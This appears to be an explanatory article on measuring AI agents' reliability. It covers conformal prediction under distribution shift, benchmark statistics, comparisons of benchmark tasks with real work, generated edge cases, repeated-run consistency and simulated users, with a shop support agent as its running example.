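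They tried this on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, predicting transfers between two states with a 90% target. Coverage was 85.2% unweighted and 89.0% with the declining weights. When they shuffled the data, the unweighted method reached 89.9%, so the shortfall came from change over time. In another test, they calibrated on US counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted changes in the Democratic vote in the rest of the country. The unweighted ranges contained the true figure for only 74.3% of those counties. An archive of quickly closed tickets is a similar sample because it holds whatever came in first.

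Barber and colleagues also point out that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the next task comes from a distribution with no resemblance to the sample.

### When the system changes and the tasks do not

Changing a system's settings also breaks exchangeability. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested this with eight small language models on four datasets. It kept the tasks the same but varied the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Evaluations that used one configuration for both calibration and testing substantially overstated reliability under other configurations.

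Firms often make changes like this to cut costs, without thinking of the result as a new system. Importance weights can't correct for them because the mix of tasks hasn't changed, so every weight is 1. The firm therefore has to repeat the calibration.

### Conformal methods for language models under shift

The weights are hard to estimate for text because a request can be worded in so many ways that hardly any wording appears in both the sample and the live log. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, first convert each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. A classifier then uses these numbers to distinguish sample prompts from live ones, and its odds become the weights.

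They used multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. They tested all 272 ordered pairs of subjects on 16 open models, with a coverage target of 90%. For every model, the ordinary method's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models more than half of the pairs missed the target. Weighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models but made the lists modestly longer. Longer lists would raise coverage under any method, but the gains were largest where the ordinary method had fallen furthest below the target, and coverage barely changed for pairs that already met it. The weights therefore seem to reflect real differences between subjects.

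The method gives up part of the 2019 guarantee. With embeddings this large, a live prompt can have a far greater weight than any checked item, and the weighted procedure would return every possible answer. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues replace the live prompt's weight with the largest weight among the checked items. Their theorem guarantees the target minus a loss like the one in Barber and colleagues' bound. Nobody can calculate that loss without checked answers from the live work.

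With its default setting, Lin and colleagues' procedure does not become more cautious when all the checked items have low weights, although they write that it does, since such weights indicate that the sample has little relevance. Suppose a new product accounts for 5% of the shop's requests and the older types keep the proportions they had in the sample. Every checked item then has a weight of 0.95, and so does the stand-in for the live request. The 0.95 cancels, so the threshold is the same as the ordinary method's. The same would happen if the new product were half of the traffic. The procedure does become more cautious when a few items carry most of the weight. The 2019 version would offer every possible answer to a question about the new product, which is useless to the customer but reflects the fact that the sample contains nothing about that product.

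Lin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method needs a batch of live prompts before it can set a threshold. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions and compared it mainly with the ordinary method. They also warn against taking longer lists as a sign that the model has become reliable.

### Why no guarantee can cover every task

The results so far concern averages over all the work, but a customer locked out of an account would prefer a guarantee for their own request. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients on average but might be wrong for every patient under 25.

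Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had proved that a guarantee for every individual case is worthless without assumptions about how the data behave. For any single request, the sample almost certainly doesn't contain that request or anything close enough to settle its right answer. A second world could match the first everywhere except in a tiny region around this request, where the right answer is different. A sample of 500 would look the same in both worlds, so the method must return the same list in both, and that list has to contain both answers. Since the other answer could be anything, the list has to contain nearly every possible answer. For numerical predictions, the expected width of the range is infinite at almost every point that doesn't have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

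Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would avoid the problem, such as one that holds for every group making up at least 10% of cases, however the group is chosen. A simple way to reach 95% within each group is to aim for 99.5% overall. If a group with a tenth of the cases failed more than 5% of the time, it would push the overall failure rate above 0.5%. Aiming for 99.5% makes the lists very long, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better.

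The promise becomes achievable when the tester names the groups in advance. The tester runs the ordinary procedure separately within each group, using only that group's checked items. For the shop, this gives:

| Task type | Checked items | Reliability level within the type | Highest target the items could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 300 | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Returns | 150 | 95.4% | 99.3% |
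| Billing disputes | 45 | 78.3% | 97.8% |
| Account recovery | 5 | 33.3% | 83.3% |

Each row still holds if the mix changes, for example if account recovery requests double next month, provided the requests within each type remain exchangeable with the checked ones. For a firm that expects its mix to change, four separate figures will therefore stay useful longer than one weighted average. They also let the firm send account recovery to staff while the agent handles the rest.

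Guarantees for each group require a larger sample, because each group needs its own checked items. A 90% target needs at least nine items per group, a 95% target needs 19 and a 99% target needs 99. These are the minimums for a finite threshold, before allowing for chance. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues' method gives a task the most cautious threshold of all the groups it belongs to. But as the collection of groups gets richer relative to the sample, the lists grow until the method is no better than aiming for 99.5% overall. The guarantee within billing disputes is also an average, so the agent could fail on every dispute in a foreign currency if nobody made those disputes a group.

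### Benchmark statistics and "similar" questions

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) study the problem using public benchmarks in the NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They separate benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, as described earlier, and work out how uncertain each one is.

Suppose a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right and always fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty, because a rerun would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 8 points either way, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. The usual confidence interval, calculated from the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is about 8 points either way in both cases, so it is too wide for benchmark accuracy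 but valid for generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*, a standard tool in other fields that evaluators of AI seldom use. In its simplest form it looks like this:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b

*P* is the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, *a* is the language model's ability, and *b* is the question's easiness. The statistical model treats the values of *b* as random draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and generalized accuracy is the average of *P* over that distribution. Analysing many language models on the same questions helps estimate how hard each question is, so uncertainty about difficulty can add less to the width of the interval.

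The mixed model was applied to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic questions in several languages). When its assumptions fitted the data, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to the plain average, with narrower intervals.

Some of NIST's secondary findings matter for anyone dividing work into task types. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models, so a shop's staff may not be able to tell which requests will be hard for the agent. NIST also compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. When the task was to judge whether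 arguments were valid, the questions were closer in difficulty and the models were less consistent on each one. Asking several times and taking the most frequent answer is therefore more likely to help with the arguments than with the tables, where models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly.

NIST defines generalized accuracy over a universe of "similar" questions, but nobody has a list of that universe or draws questions from it. The statistical model treats the benchmark's questions as if they were a random sample from it, so the universe has whatever mix of subjects, wording and difficulty the benchmark has. A buyer's own work may have a different mix, and narrower intervals don't reduce that difference. NIST covers real-world outcomes separately in TEVV-Athlon, a testing framework it announced in August (NIST, 2026).

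If the shop's owner treated the 500 archived requests as a benchmark, the generalized accuracy would be 95.2%, with an interval from about 93% to 97%. That interval is fair for further requests from the same archive, but it excludes the live figure of 88.0%. The owner could add a term for each task type to the mixed model and average its predictions using live shares, which amounts to importance weighting with some smoothing. With only five items on account recovery, the smoothing would pull that type's estimate towards the much higher rates of the others. If account recovery is as hard as those five items suggest, the smoothed figure would be too high.

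## Surveys comparing test sets with the work people do

Reweighting cannot supply a success rate for work that a test set leaves out, so it helps to know how much existing test sets leave out. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the whole US labour market. The benchmarks are for *agents*, systems that use software to carry out a task in several steps. Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming and contain very little management or legal work.

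### Mapping benchmark tasks to occupations

Comparing test sets with the work people do requires sorting both into the same categories. Wang and colleagues took their categories from O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and activities in each of 1,016 occupations. They classified work by *domain*, which groups the occupations into 23 job families, and by *skill*, which covers 41 activities, such as getting information or working with computers, regardless of occupation.

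To measure the work, they took the number of workers and the median salary in each occupation from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A job family's employment is the total number of workers in its occupations. Its economic weight is the sum of each occupation's workers times its median salary, so an occupation with 100,000 workers and a median salary of $50,000 adds $5 billion. The same activity can be part of many jobs, so for activities they multiplied each occupation's workers by O\*NET's rating of how important the activity is in that job. They warn that the result approximates an activity's importance and doesn't count the people who do it.

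Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 each benchmark task's instructions and the list of categories, and had it select every category that applied. They then compared each category's share of benchmark tasks with its shares of employment and pay.

GPT-5 read 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, about a seventh. To save money, Wang and colleagues drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added few new categories. This also changes how much each benchmark counts toward the result. WorkArena has 16,833 tasks in office software and SWE-Bench Multimodal has 510 programming tasks, but each contributes 300. That seems sensible, because three very large benchmarks hold two thirds of all the tasks and would otherwise dominate.

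### Over- and under-represented work

Computer and mathematical work has by far the most benchmark tasks, although Wang and colleagues put it at only 7.6% of US employment. Three other fields have very few, even though most of their work is digital and therefore open to an agent in principle:

| Field | Share of benchmark tasks | Share of the field's work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
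| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |

These shares are out of 19,179 entries, apparently because a task counts once for every domain it falls under. Legal work's 0.3% is about 60 entries. Wang and colleagues single out management as a field that looks even more neglected when pay is considered. They suggest that benchmark builders prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results easy to check.

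They also report that the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domain classification and 85.4% of the skill classification, which matches 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. This is a looser measure than task coverage as defined earlier, because it gives every job family the same weight however much work it contains. A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more job families. WebShop, a simulated online shop with 12,251 tasks, covers two, while GDPval, an OpenAI set of 220 professional tasks, covers 11.

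Wang and colleagues' finding on skills is weaker than it sounds. They report that benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which together make up less than 5% of employment, but their separate figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. More importantly, the average share across the 41 activities is 2.4%, so neither activity is unusually rare. The clearer gap is in interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs and almost absent from the benchmarks.

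A field can also have plenty of easy test tasks and no hard ones. Wang and colleagues measured a task's complexity by the number of distinct steps in agents' recorded runs. Outside computing, business and office work, they found hardly any tasks with more than six steps.

### Checks on the mapping

GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. The paper describes the human check in two ways. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% for domains and 93% for skills. The students graded GPT-5's answers instead of classifying the tasks themselves, which probably raised agreement. Some disagreements have no right answer. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work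 or as computing.

An error rate near 10% would affect about 1,900 of the 19,179 entries, so small shares, such as the one for legal work, are only rough. Wang and colleagues reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and found that their stopping rule gave stable results. The reshuffling used only tasks they had already drawn, so it can't show whether the other 62,000 tasks contain something different.

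### Employment, usage logs and workers' preferences

Employment data count people by occupation, which is only one way to define real work. Usage logs count the requests that people bring to a particular product. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, set these side by side for its Claude models, using the logs and a survey of about 9,700 Claude users:

| Field | Claude sessions | Surveyed users' occupations | US employment |
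|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | about 30% | about 30% | 4% |
| Management | 4% | 23% | 7% |

Managers evidently use Claude mostly for things other than management, so management would get almost six times as much weight in a test set weighted by users' occupations as in one weighted by their requests. Management's share of employment is also five times its share of benchmark tasks. Classification errors could explain that gap only if most of the errors were missed management tasks.

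The 4% figure for computing is about half the 7.6% in Wang and colleagues, although both draw on the same government survey. The reason for the difference is unclear, but computing is heavily over-represented by either figure.

Logs include personal requests, which employment data doesn't cover. These made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The mix also depends on when the sample is taken. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic (2026) based the March edition on a single week in February. The Decoder reports that in the three months before that week, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude's website and apps, so even a test set that matched the logs would have needed updating.

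People are also less likely to use a system for work it does badly, so logs can miss the tasks for which a firm is considering a new agent. Logs from different companies are not directly comparable either. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that Anthropic sorted conversations into its own groupings of O\*NET tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI used a broader O\*NET category. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that companies publish only aggregated data, which limits what researchers can do with it.

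A third approach is to ask workers. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated the duties of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take them over. Li and colleagues chose 35 occupations with an average rating above 3, ranking them by total wages. From these occupations, they kept the duties rated above 3 that an agent could do and a marker could check on a computer. Hired specialists outlined tasks based on these duties and, with AI assistance, developed them into a benchmark of 130 tasks.

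This produces different tasks than selecting by economic value alone. Reporters most wanted help checking facts against source material. A GDPval task for reporters is to produce an edited article from a supplied packet of sources, whereas the JobBench task is to compare several years of water-quality records and work out which communities are at risk.

A worker's wish to hand over a duty doesn't show how often it comes up, so a tedious task done once a month may rate higher than one done every hour. In the last stage of selecting tasks for JobBench, Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the runs, taken together, met more than 90% of the marking criteria. This removes faulty tasks, but also sound ones that were too hard for the agents. They say that JobBench is not meant for validating a deployment.

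### How teams running agents build test sets

A firm needs the distribution of its own requests, which none of these sources provides. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots. Fifteen had no test set with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users.

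The other five built their own test sets. One had experts label a new set, and four adapted existing material such as test cases, logs and support tickets. Teams in several fields all began with trusted questions and answers, collected users' interactions, and added to the set after expert review.

A set like this resembles the firm's work more than a public benchmark does, but it may still have the wrong mix of tasks. Support tickets over-represent the problems that people reported, and reviewers may prefer instructive cases to routine ones. The success rate on the whole set is hard to interpret unless the team records how each item was chosen.

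One reason so few teams have a test set is the time it takes to build one. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data. In a separate survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation methods said they used human checking. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

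*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 17 had little confidence that a model update improved their product.

Lu and colleagues also built 94 tasks with seven companies, spending about a month with each. One company, which handles clinical trial data, first said it needed to convert Word documents into JSON, a structured data format. The researchers learned in meetings that the agent also had to identify the phases of the trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to form fields and check the constraints. Someone classifying the task from the original description would have called it simple clerical work.

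### What a coverage gap means for reliability

Wang and colleagues show that agent benchmarks contain little legal or management work. A survey of test content measures only how much of a test covers each kind of work, so this finding doesn't show that agents do worse at legal or management work.

JobBench, which marks all its occupations in the same way, gives no clear sign that agents fail more often in fields that benchmarks neglect. Claude Opus 4.7, the highest scorer at 45.9%, got 46.6% on architecture and engineering, which benchmarks neglect, 39.2% on computer and mathematical work, which they favour, and 38.8% on management. These scores are only a rough indication, because the main set has just 65 tasks and nobody matched the difficulty across fields.

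Occupations are too broad to serve as task types, because tasks in the same occupation can differ widely in difficulty. JobBench has an easier set covering the same 35 occupations, on which scores are 26 to 31 points higher. A test set could therefore match a firm's mix of occupations exactly and still give a score that is wrong by that much for the firm's work.

Benchmark builders can reply that they were not trying to represent the economy. They may want to compare models or test a single skill, and a programming test can do that without any legal tasks. Wang and colleagues concede that programming ability helps with other kinds of work. They also counted only benchmarks for agents, and note that simpler, single-step tests already cover many neglected fields well.

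This is a good defence of a test for one skill, but a weaker one of a test for comparing models, because the ranking can depend on the mix of work. Under the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 36.9% on JobBench overall and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 36.7%. Opus leads by 9 points on administrative work and trails by 12 on arts and media, though some of these gaps could be due to small numbers of tasks. Neither purpose justifies quoting the score as an estimate of reliability on other work.

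Even a benchmark that matched the US economy perfectly would not match the work most buyers need done. The shop's support agent does no management or legal work, and account recovery, which makes up a tenth of its requests, would hardly appear in a national sample. The shop's owner would learn more by doing a small version of the same survey, sorting the test set and a month of live requests into the same task types and comparing the shares.

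## Experiments with generated edge cases

When a test set has too few requests of one type, as the shop's does for account recovery, the owner can wait for more to arrive or write some. An *edge case* is a legitimate task with rare or extreme features, such as a request from a customer who has lost access to both the account and its registered email address. Writing cases also lets the owner experiment by changing a single condition in a request and checking whether the agent still gets it right.

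### How testers make edge cases

Most generated cases start as an ordinary request that the tester changes in one respect. For the shop's agent, the changes might be:

| Change | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the limit of a field | A return requested on day 30 of a 30-day period, and another on day 31 | Accept the return on day 30 and refuse it on day 31 |
| Missing information | A refund request without an order number | Ask for the number |
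| Contradictory information | The customer reports a missing parcel that the record lists as returned | Raise the conflict before refunding anything |
| Paraphrase | "wheres my stuff, ordered tues" | Same as for the full sentence |
| Tool fault | The order database times out | Try again, then tell the customer |
| Changed data format | The database returns "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" | Same as before |

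Values at a limit are the easiest to grade because the shop's own rule gives the answer. Some failures occur only when two conditions combine. For example, an agent might handle a missing order number or a database timeout correctly when each occurs alone, by asking for the number or coping with the timeout, but make up an order when both occur together.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose the owner varies the task type, how the customer identifies the order, the wording, the state of the database and the date format, with four values for each. These five settings have 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations. *Pairwise testing* uses a much smaller set in which every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting.

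The set needs at least 16 tests, because two settings have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values and each test can cover only one of them. Sixteen tests are also enough for five settings. In the table below, the row is the value of setting 1, the column is the value of setting 2, and the three digits in each cell are the values of settings 3, 4 and 5.

| | Setting 2: value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
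| Setting 1: value 1 | 111 | 234 | 342 | 423 |
| Value 2 | 222 | 143 | 431 | 314 |
| Value 3 | 333 | 412 | 124 | 241 |
| Value 4 | 444 | 321 | 213 | 132 |

Five settings form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so the tests have to cover 160 combinations. Each test covers ten, and no combination appears twice. NIST calls a table like this a *covering array* and publishes many of them.

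Some combinations can't occur in practice. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which constraints leave 34 valid tests out of 36. Deleting an impossible test from the table above would also remove the nine other pairs it covers, so the tester has to build a new array that satisfies the constraint.

The case for testing pairs comes from conventional software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two conditions caused most failures, and that nearly all involved six or fewer. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused about 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Pairwise tests would therefore have triggered about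 70% of that server's failures. The 16 tests above contain only a quarter of the possible three-way combinations. For strong assurance, NIST recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations, which would take at least 256 tests here, though it does not promise that this will find every defect.

The pattern may not hold for language models. *TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing deep-learning systems, describes the pattern as an assumption of combinatorial testing. A conventional program also tends to fail every time the conditions that trigger a fault occur, whereas an agent might fail on one run in three under the same conditions. One success with a given pair of conditions is therefore weak evidence that the agent handles that pair reliably.

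Coverage also depends on how the tester defines the settings, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If the tester treats "many typos" as one value of a wording setting, the array will pair it with a database timeout. If the tester splits wording into two settings, the kind of change and its strength, the array will pair the timeout with typos and with strong changes, but possibly never with many typos.

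### Tests that need no answer key

Writing a correct answer for thousands of generated cases would cost as much as checking a large random sample. Software engineers avoid much of this work with *metamorphic tests*, which check the relation between a program's outputs for two related inputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to language models in CheckList, a testing method with free software. CheckList has three types of test:

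- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple cases with known answers. Templates can produce these in bulk, for example by putting different verbs and nouns into "I didn't love the food".
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the output the same, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint to an airline.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output a known way. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its sentiment more positive.

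Invariance and directional tests don't need labeled answers, so testers can run them on raw messages from users. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed the place names in messages to airlines, Google's commercial sentiment service failed the test 20.8% of the time.

CheckList also revealed differences between models that scored almost the same on a standard test. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to detect duplicate questions, had accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3% on that test. For example, when two questions differed only in asking about someone's life "before becoming" or "after becoming" an agent, BERT got every case wrong and RoBERTa got every case right. In a study of practitioners, those using CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

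An invariance test detects only one kind of error, inconsistency. A support agent that refused every return would pass every paraphrase test. Random variation can also look like sensitivity to wording. If an agent gets a request right 80% of the time however the customer phrases it, one of two runs will succeed and the other fail 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The tester therefore has to repeat the original request too, and count only the disagreement between paraphrases that exceeds the disagreement between repeats.

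### Success on every run and success on at least one

Repeated runs give two measures that a single run can't. *Pass@k* is the probability that an agent succeeds on at least one of *k* attempts at the same task, and *pass^k* is the probability that it succeeds on all of them. If the agent's success rate on a task is *p* and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. A benchmark reports the average of each over its tasks.

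Two agents with the same average can differ widely on both:

| Agent | Success per run | At least one of five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Right 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

The consistent agent is easier to deploy, because the owner can find the tasks it fails and send them to staff. A customer who writes once has the same chance of a right answer from either agent. Consistency matters when the same request keeps coming back, or when two customers in the same position should get the same refund decision.

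### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combined repeated runs with generated changes. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used all 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. They also used tau-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, but kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit found errors in the other 24.

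They tested each model under four kinds of condition:

- They ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as the load on the provider's servers.
- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Software injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. Timeouts, server errors and rate limits made up three quarters of them.
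- Software changed the interfaces by renaming fields, altering date and time formats and wrapping responses in an extra layer.

For each kind of change, the robustness score is the success rate under the change divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 40% to 36%. The overall reliability score is the average of robustness, consistency across runs, and predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe violations.

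Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most models scored near the maximum when faults were injected or interfaces changed, but scores on paraphrased tasks differed widely between models. On tau-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the task, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service task allows few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to a completely different web search.

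Consistency was low for every model. Princeton University's summary of the results, *Key Findings*, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial throughout. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to solve a task.

The consistency measure makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. It averages (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the observed success rate, so an agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0. With only five runs per task, that agent would score 0.2 on average. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence of inconsistency, since the true values are probably even lower.

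Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate than that of earlier models, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing the tasks they would fail from those they would complete. On tau-bench, stated confidence was almost useless for identifying likely failures, except for modest results from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. A firm that plans to hand low-confidence requests to staff should separately test whether low confidence predicts failure.

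The near-ceiling scores under faults are weaker evidence than they look. According to the published pseudocode, the software injects a fault and then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. A fault therefore persists through the retries and reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls. In a task with ten tool calls, the agent has an 81% chance of encountering no such faults. The scores show that agents cope with occasional faults, but not how they would handle an outage that lasts all afternoon. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only some of the disruptions that agents encounter in use.

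This ceiling also slows the growth of the overall score, because the fault and interface scores make up two ninths of it and had little room to rise. The lack of progress on consistency is better evidence than the overall trend that reliability lags behind accuracy.

Some paraphrases were not equivalent to the originals. In one published example, the task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names France and Paris, which does part of the agent's reasoning for it. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve all the information, but the filter described in the paper removed only leftover formatting and texts shorter than ten characters. Every model received the same paraphrases, so the models can still be compared. The size of a drop is less certain, because some paraphrases may have made the task easier and others may have lost a necessary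 detail.

### Language models that play the customer

Tau-bench also uses a language model to play the customer, because a person would have to hold a new conversation for every run. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this substitute by having 451 people play the customer in 165 tau-bench tasks and comparing them with 31 simulated users. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on as many as 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models playing the customer gave a higher success rate than people did.

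Simulated users were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give all the relevant details at once and to change approach politely when something went wrong, where a person might complain. Zhou and colleagues found that 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. On their 0-to-100 index of similarity to real users, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

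Some of the 14-point gap in success may come from the participants rather than the agent. They were acting out written instructions, and tau-bench counts a task as failed unless the final database matches the expected one. If a participant misread the instructions, the task could fail even though the agent handled the conversation well. Participants said the conversation was successful in 70.6% of the cases that tau-bench marked as failures, although they may not have known every airline or shop policy. Even so, 14 points is about twice the 7.2-point gap between the shop's archive sample and its live requests. An owner who corrected the mix of tasks but tested with simulated customers could still badly misjudge the agent's reliability.

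The error does not always go in the same direction. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 tau-bench retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by running GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times, so the simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%. That small difference hides larger ones:

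| Success with simulated customers | Success with US participants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

Selection explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five runs in a row about a third of the time, so new simulated runs would probably have produced some successes too. Selection doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%, though each level had only three tasks.

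The measured success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues got a success rate of 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Testing with a single simulated customer also misses differences between groups of real customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively. Differences between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

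Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator behave more like a person by writing a prompt based on their findings. When they tested it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. The similar question of how realistic simulated tools are is discussed in the section on replaying traffic.

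### From generated failures to failures in use

A generated case can isolate the cause of a failure because one condition changes while everything else stays the same. If the shop's agent handles 96 of 100 return requests correctly when the database works and 70 of the same 100 when the database times out, the mix of requests can't explain the drop. The owner would only need to rule out ordinary variation between runs. A random sample of live requests might contain too few timeouts to show the effect.

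The share of generated cases that the agent fails is not its failure rate in use, because the tester decides how many cases of each kind to write. Suppose the owner writes 100 cases for each of three conditions, and no live request has more than one of them:

| Condition | Failures in 100 generated cases | Share of live requests | Failures per 1,000 live requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing order number | 20 | 10% | 20 |
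| Database timeout | 50 | 1% | 5 |
| Contradictory details | 80 | 0.5% | 4 |
| All | 150 of 300 | 11.5% | 29 |

The agent fails half of the generated cases, but these conditions cause only 29 failures per 1,000 live requests. The condition with the lowest failure rate causes the most live failures, so ranking the conditions by failure rate reverses their order of importance. If the owner had written only cases with a missing order number, the agent would have failed 20% of the generated cases, with no change in the agent or its customers.

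The same caution applies to CheckList's most striking results. Google's and Amazon's services misread every test sentence of one type, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". This shows a weakness with negation, but few customers write such sentences. Methods that use earlier failures to choose later tests, which the next section covers, can also raise the failure percentage.

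As with importance weighting, multiplying the result for each condition by that condition's share of live requests works only if the generated cases are as hard as live requests with the same condition. The owner therefore has to check some real requests.

### Checking that generated cases are valid

Rarity alone is a poor reason to dismiss a failure on a generated case, since a rare failure can be serious. Developers sometimes dismiss these failures as unrealistic, which is reasonable when the case could never occur, or when it has no single right answer but is marked as if it had one.

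Starting from real material reduces the risk. Ribeiro and colleagues made many of their invariance tests by altering messages that people had sent to airlines. When a language model suggested words for the templates, the tester could sort and filter them before use. Paraphrases also need a person to check that they contain every necessary fact and do not give away part of the answer.

Answer keys also need checking. Rabanser and colleagues found significantly higher accuracy on the 26 verified tau-bench airline tasks than on the full set. Confidence also matched success more closely on the verified tasks, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

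Zhou and colleagues compared people with other people on the same tasks, which shows how much disagreement to expect even from a perfect user simulator. They advise developers to improve a simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluate it with a separate set. Otherwise the simulator may match only the conversations its developers have already seen.

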